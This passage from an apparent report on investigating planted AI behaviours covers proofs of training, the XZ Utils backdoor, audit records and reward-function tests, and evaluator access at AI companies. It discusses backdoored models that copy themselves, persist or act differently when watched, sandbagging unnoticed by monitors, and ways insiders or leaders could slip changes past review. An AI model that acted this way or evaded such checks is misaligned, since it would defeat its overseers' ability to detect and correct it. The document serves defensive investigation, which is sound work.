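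The starting weights need a separate proof. If a company downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on harmless data, it can truthfully prove every step of the fine-tuning, but the backdoor may survive, as it did in the Sleeper Agents experiment. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) begins its proof from a public model, so everyone can see the starting weights, but this does not show that they are clean. Liu and Sharma also make no claim about the starting weights and assume that the verifier can inspect them. The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues gives reason to doubt that inspection would always be enough.

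A complete proof would therefore have to go back to the random numbers that pretraining started from, and each stage's final weights would have to match the next stage's starting weights. If the original model's developer kept no suitable records, no later user can supply the missing part of the proof.

### Using a proof in an inquiry into intent

A failed check may have an innocent cause, such as a crash, a lost file or an unrecorded change of hardware. A passed check is only weak evidence of innocence, since someone may have planted the behaviour using the declared data. As an invented example, suppose the check fails for 2% of honest runs and 30% of runs in which somebody planted a behaviour. A failure would then multiply the odds of planting by 15, and a pass would reduce them by less than a third. If the odds started at 1 to 1,000, a failure would raise them to about 1 to 67.

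An investigator could learn more by testing the rerun model's behaviour as well as comparing its weights. If the released checkpoint copies itself during ordinary tasks and a faithful rerun from the previous checkpoint does not, something outside the declared training probably introduced the behaviour, though the investigator would need several reruns to rule out chance. A deliberate but undeclared change would then be much more plausible than a side effect of the declared data.

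If the reruns reproduce the behaviour, the cause must be in the declared data, the code, the random numbers or the earlier weights. The investigator can then remove suspicious documents and train again. If the behaviour disappears, those documents contributed to it. Retraining takes a lot of compute when the documents are scattered, because the new run has to start before the model saw the first of them.

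The commitments also show what the developer had declared before the behaviour was discovered. A developer that wanted to blame an outsider by adding web pages to its archive would have to do so before training, rather than once it was under suspicion. The hashes do not identify who wrote a document or approved its use, but an investigator can use them to match the document with web archives and the company's access logs.

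Proofs of this kind constrain a lone insider more than a developer acting as an organisation. An insider who secretly adds a training step risks a mismatch, and so may have to send the poisoned data through the normal process, where colleagues could notice it. A developer that had agreed to plant the behaviour could declare the data, or cite trade secrets and withhold the proof.

These methods also have to be in place before training begins, so DeepSeek and xAI could now use them to settle the questions about R1 and Grok only if they had kept suitable records at the time. Even the best record would not show why somebody chose a particular document, because the proof would be the same whether an engineer added a poisoned file by mistake or on purpose.

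## Reviewing training code and records: lessons from the XZ Utils backdoor

An investigator has to read the training code and related records to find out why somebody added a file to a model's training data. In a well-documented 2024 case involving ordinary software, a trusted contributor hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression library that many Linux systems use. An engineer discovered it while investigating a small slowdown.

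### How the backdoor got in

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small improvements, and the early ones seem harmless even in hindsight, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In 2022, people using other names complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over some of the work. Many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so these people were probably invented to pressure Collin. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 also published the releases.

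Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024. Most of it went into the test files, which are sample compressed files that developers use to check the library and that nobody expects to read. The rest was in a build script, which helps turn source code into a finished program. The malicious version of this script was only in the release archive, the package that Linux distributions download, and not in the public source code. On affected systems, the backdoor let the attacker run commands without logging in, through the standard remote access program, SSH.

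Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that SSH logins on a pre-release version of Debian Linux were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. Freund had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Freund first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to XZ Utils itself. Few distributions had adopted the affected versions by then.

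The backdoor also evaded detection in simple ways. It stayed inactive under some debugging tools, and the build script inserted it only into packages built for certain Linux distributions. Freund thought the package restriction was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

### Review what was built

Someone who read all the public source code would have missed the script that activated the backdoor, because it was only in the release archive. Comparing the two would have revealed the extra file, but archives normally contain extra build scripts, so this alone was weak evidence. Comparing the script with its standard version would have been more revealing, because it would have shown Jia Tan's changes.

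In model training, the public source code corresponds to the approved plan, which includes the reviewed code, the list of data sets and the intended settings. The release archive corresponds to what the computers actually ran and what users received. A reviewer should therefore start with the released weights and work back to the plan, checking that each stage really produced the next. Forethought suspects that companies do not yet reliably prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for another and that, if so, a swap is probably the easiest way to give users a secretly loyal model. A review of the original training run would miss such a swap, however thorough the review was.

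The reviewer also needs the software that surrounded the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a dormant instruction in an agent's memory, plugins or startup files can lead to the same actions as a backdoor in the weights. If a model copied itself while a customer was using it, the review should cover those files as well as the training records.

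### Expect the author to be trusted

Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils for more than two years before adding the backdoor. Someone planning to plant a behaviour in a model has as much reason to do good work as an honest colleague. A good record is therefore little evidence of honesty (its likelihood ratio is close to 1) and should not exempt anyone from review.

Jia Tan could both change the code and publish the release, so no second person had to look at the finished archive. An AI developer can avoid this by requiring a second person to approve each change to the training data or scoring rules, and by giving a third person control of the logs. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, strict access controls and programmes for detecting insider threats. Forethought adds that a company may need to keep the details of its data filters from most staff, since an insider who knew them could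 keep revising poisoned data until it passed.

Unlike Collin, who knew Jia Tan only through online messages, a company normally knows who its employees are. It can therefore trace a log entry to a real person, provided that nobody else used the account.

### What to inspect in a training run

The table lists the main records and some possible traces of planted replication, persistence or evasion. The traces are informed guesses, because there is no well-documented case of anyone planting self-replication in a commercial model.

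| Record | What to compare | Possible trace of planting | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lists and filters | The files that the run loaded and the approved list | Texts about copying or avoiding monitors that bypassed a filter | Useful security material that the filter wrongly rejects |
| Instructions for generating synthetic data | The instructions used and the version that colleagues reviewed | Requests for examples of agents that copy themselves or act differently when watched | Examples for training a monitor |
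| Reinforcement-learning tasks and reward functions | Scores with and without the suspect behaviour | Higher scores for copying, staying on or going unnoticed | Tasks that require a service to stay available |
| Run settings | The settings at launch and the approved ones | An extra data source or a disabled monitor | A late correction or a leftover from a test |
| Checkpoint lineage | The final weights of each stage and the starting weights of the next | A checkpoint that no recorded training explains | A restart after a crash |
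| Access logs and approvals | The people who made changes and the people who approved them | Self-approved changes, borrowed accounts or missing entries | An emergency repair |

Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, can be easier to review than web text because a reviewer can read the instructions that produced it. A few pages of instructions may have produced millions of examples. The reviewer should also sample the examples, in case somebody changed the instructions partway through or added examples by hand. If a company generates data during training, nobody can check that data when the data list is approved. Forethought suggests that companies might use such data only after tracking and vetting its origin, because someone with access to the partly trained model might be able to tailor harmless-looking data to it.

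Reward functions, the scoring rules of reinforcement learning, deserve especially close attention because they can teach a behaviour that no training document describes. Some are ordinary code. Others are themselves models, and their weights are as hard to read as the suspect's. A reviewer can test both kinds on pairs of episodes that differ in only one respect, such as whether the agent left a copy of itself running:

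G = average over pairs of (score with the copy − score without it)

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. If G is 0.3 for tasks about overloaded servers and zero for office tasks, the function probably just rewards good administration. If G is 0.05 for office tasks, where copying serves no purpose, the reviewer should find out which part of the function is responsible and who added it. The cause might still be a bug, such as a rule that counts any running program as progress. To look for rewarded evasion, the reviewer could use pairs that differ only in whether the agent can see signs of a monitor.

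Changes to the checks need as much scrutiny as changes to the data. In July 2023, Jia Tan made an automated testing service skip a feature that the backdoor later used, and gave a technical reason for it. The *Timeline* says this change may have been innocuous on its own. A similar change in a company's records might be a filter exemption that somebody added just before an important run and removed afterwards.

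### Where the comparison with software fails

After Freund found the build script, he and others could unscramble it, extract the hidden code and trace much of what it did. Nobody can read a model's weights in this way, and reviewers who find a suspicious document in the training data cannot tell from it what the model learned.

Software is also much easier to rebuild than a large model. A small library takes minutes to compile, and with some care two builds can be identical. Training a large model can take months, and reruns never match exactly, although cryptographic proofs of training reduce this problem.

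Investigators would probably also lack the clue that exposed the XZ backdoor, which was slow logins. The backdoor slowed logins by giving the computer extra code to run, but a model of a given size does about the same amount of work per token whatever its weights contain. Investigators would be more likely to notice unexpected activity around the model, such as the network traffic that led Alibaba's team to ROME's actions.

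Recovery is also harder for an AI model than for ordinary software. Debian returned to an older version of XZ Utils on the day Freund privately warned its developers. An AI company can return to an earlier checkpoint, but it first has to establish that the checkpoint doesn't already contain the planted behaviour.

### How often reviewers find sabotage

Experiments on auditing models offer only indirect evidence about code review. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, the researcher classified all five models correctly, but with only three saboteurs and two harmless models, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% and the false alarm rate as high as 78%, each at 95% confidence. The audit also covered the models' behaviour, not the code and data that produced them, and someone who is good at recognising hostile transcripts may still miss a malicious line in a reward function.

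In experiments with older models, simple AI monitors failed to notice when a model deliberately did machine-learning work badly, although Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* judged that humans would have noticed.

False alarms could overwhelm a review even if detection were good. Suppose a company makes 50,000 code changes in a year, one of them is sabotage, and a reviewer catches 80% of sabotage and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary changes. The reviewer would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 1,250 would be genuine. If the company limited this review to the 2,000 changes that affected the data or rewards of a released model, about one alarm in 50 would be genuine. The narrower review is practical, but it would miss sabotage in places few people would think to include, such as XZ's test files.

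These rates are invented, but a company could measure its own by inserting known sabotage into some copies of its code and ordinary bugs into others, then asking reviewers to tell them apart. Without the ordinary bugs, a reviewer who called every bug sabotage would get a perfect score. Sabotage and ordinary bugs can also occur together. The first backdoored version of XZ Utils caused crashes on another Linux distribution, Gentoo, apparently because of a genuine bug.

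Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise larger exercises of this kind, in which intelligence agencies would test the security of AI companies' systems and private security firms would try to poison advanced models. Forethought proposes that the attackers first work against a fixed defence and the defenders then revise it until they win reliably. The revised defence would also have to work on new attacks, since the defenders could otherwise win by learning to catch only the old ones.

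### When a model wrote the code

An AI model, rather than a person, may have written a suspicious change. Treutlein and colleagues report that Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data, monitor other agents and assess the alignment of newly trained models. A flaw in one model could therefore affect both the work and its review.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of sabotage and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. Two copies of the same model may miss almost the same cases, so the second review may add little. If the reviewing model has a backdoor of its own, a trigger hidden in the code could make it approve the change. Forethought raises this possibility for monitoring models in general. A human reviewer or a model with a different training history would be a more independent check, though models from different companies can still share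 data and blind spots.

To establish intent, an investigator needs both the code and the conversation that led to it. If an engineer told the model to reward copying, the request is evidence of what the engineer wanted. If the engineer asked only for faster code, the model might have made a mistake, followed an instruction hidden in a file it had read, shown a behaviour that somebody had planted in it earlier, or been overeager, like the Gemini models in *Gram*.

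Repeating the request can help to separate these explanations. The investigator would need the same model, instructions and files, because small differences could change the result. If the model makes the suspicious change repeatedly, the investigator can remove the files one at a time to look for a hidden instruction, then try another model. If the model never makes the change in 100 attempts, it probably does so less than 3% of the time, and it becomes more plausible that a person edited the code afterwards and let the model be blamed. A complete log of the original session could show directly whether the model made the change.

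### Who asked, why, and who approved

The records of XZ Utils contain unusually good evidence of intent because Jia Tan had to explain the changes in public. In early March 2024, testers began seeing Valgrind errors that the backdoor caused. On 8 March, Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which the *Timeline* calls a misdirection. The next day, Jia Tan made the real fix by replacing the two test files that contained the backdoor, and said the new files would be easier to reproduce.

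Jia Tan's explanation was false, and the timing suggests that Jia Tan knew it. A maintainer who had honestly misdiagnosed the fault, without knowing about the backdoor, would have had no reason to expect that replacing two unused test files would stop the errors. Freund also considered whether someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

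For a suspicious change to a model's training, an investigator would look for the same kinds of evidence.

- **Who asked for it.** The account in the log may belong to someone who was carrying out a request, so the investigator also needs the messages and task descriptions that came before the change. The same gap remains in the case of Grok's edited prompt.
- **What reason they gave.** An investigator can test a technical reason. If somebody added documents to improve coding, did anyone measure coding afterwards, and would other documents have done as well?
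- **Who approved it.** An approver may have seen only a one-line summary, in which case the approval covers the summary and not the contents of the file.
- **Whether anyone concealed it.** AI companies keep most training details from outsiders for commercial reasons, so ordinary secrecy says little. Hiding a change from colleagues who would normally review it is much more suspicious.

A false reason given for a change can be strong evidence that the change was planted. For example, if people gave false reasons for 40% of planted changes and 2% of innocent ones (invented figures), finding a false reason would multiply the odds that the change was planted by 20. If the false reason was itself the concealment, the investigator should not multiply the odds again for concealment.

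Hindsight can make innocent records look sinister. Once people knew about the XZ backdoor, two years of helpful contributions looked like preparation, although an honest contributor would have made many of the same ones. The records also list Collin as the person who committed a later change, which disabled a security feature through a small typing error. The *Timeline* suggests that Collin probably missed the error. An investigator can guard against hindsight by giving the same records to someone who does not know which change is under suspicion.

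The investigator also has to show what the person who made a change wanted the model to do. An engineer might deliberately add hundreds of server-administration exercises to the model's training, truthfully explain why, and be surprised when the model copies itself. The records would then show a deliberate change whose result the engineer did not intend.

### An insider or the leadership

An insider acting alone has to get around the company's review, which tends to leave contradictions in the records. The company's leaders would normally want to find the culprit, so investigators can expect help from its security team.

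Leaders who control the review may not need to get around it, because they can approve the data, assign the work to people who do not know its purpose, and classify the records as confidential. The actual run would then match the approved plan. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the original developer has unusually broad power to plant a behaviour because it controls the training, checkpoints, evaluations and records of where everything came from.

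| Evidence | If an insider evaded review | If leaders controlled the review |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Missing, or based on a false description | Probably complete |
| The plan and the actual run | Likely to differ somewhere | May match exactly |
| Gaps in the logs | Hard to explain under company policy | Possibly authorised by company policy |
| Most useful witnesses | The reviewers whom the insider deceived | Staff whom leaders excluded or told not to ask |
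| Most useful copies of records | Logs that the insider could not edit | Copies outside the company's control |

Records outside the company's control might include a cloud provider's computing bills, a data supplier's delivery records and outside evaluators' notes. These are unlikely to contain an admission of wrongdoing, but they can contradict the company's account. For example, if a bill shows a week of computing that is missing from the training records, investigators could ask staff what it was used for.

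### Who can see the records

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. This goes further than in 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report using internal documents, written answers and staff interviews.

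The new access could extend to the relevant training records. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that embedded evaluators would help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this promise but argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Revocable access is still useful against a lone insider, because Anthropic would also want to catch that person, but it offers much less protection if the company's leaders are the suspects.

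Outsiders may also be unable to check what the evaluators found. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some relevant information, including details of its training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. An accusation of planting would be harder to handle this way, because the person accused would need to see the evidence to respond.

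A British parliamentary committee tried to get the full report. On 4 December, White (2026) declined on Anthropic's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

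OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside assessors in November 2026. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include discussions with employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

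Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for one of the four. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, selected evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The list does not mention training data, reward code or approval records. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Two of the terms would help if OpenAI withheld something important: Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

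Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI comes closer to a review of reward functions. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months there, partly to examine whether training gives models an incentive to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. They might find a planted incentive, but they are investigating the models' behaviour, and finding out which employee wanted it would need a different inquiry.

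The European Commission can investigate a developer without being invited. Since August 2026, it has had the power under the EU's AI Act to require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information, request access to the model and its source code, and fine a developer that refuses or gives misleading answers. These powers are meant for checking compliance with the Act and investigating large-scale risks, so an inquiry might find that a company's records were inadequate without finding out who planted a behaviour. The Commission would also have to know what to ask for, and a false data list can look complete to someone who has never seen the training system.

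Courts have better means of investigating intent. Depending on the country and the type of case, a judge can order a company to hand over private messages and logs, and witnesses may have to answer questions under oath. But someone first has to bring a case, and usually needs some evidence before a judge will allow a wide search. The judge may also restrict trade secrets to the lawyers and their experts, so the public may never see the decisive records. A case can take years, and the company may delete messages and old checkpoints long before it ends under its normal retention rules. An investigator who suspects that a behavior was planted should therefore immediately ask for these records to be kept, even before knowing which ones will matter.
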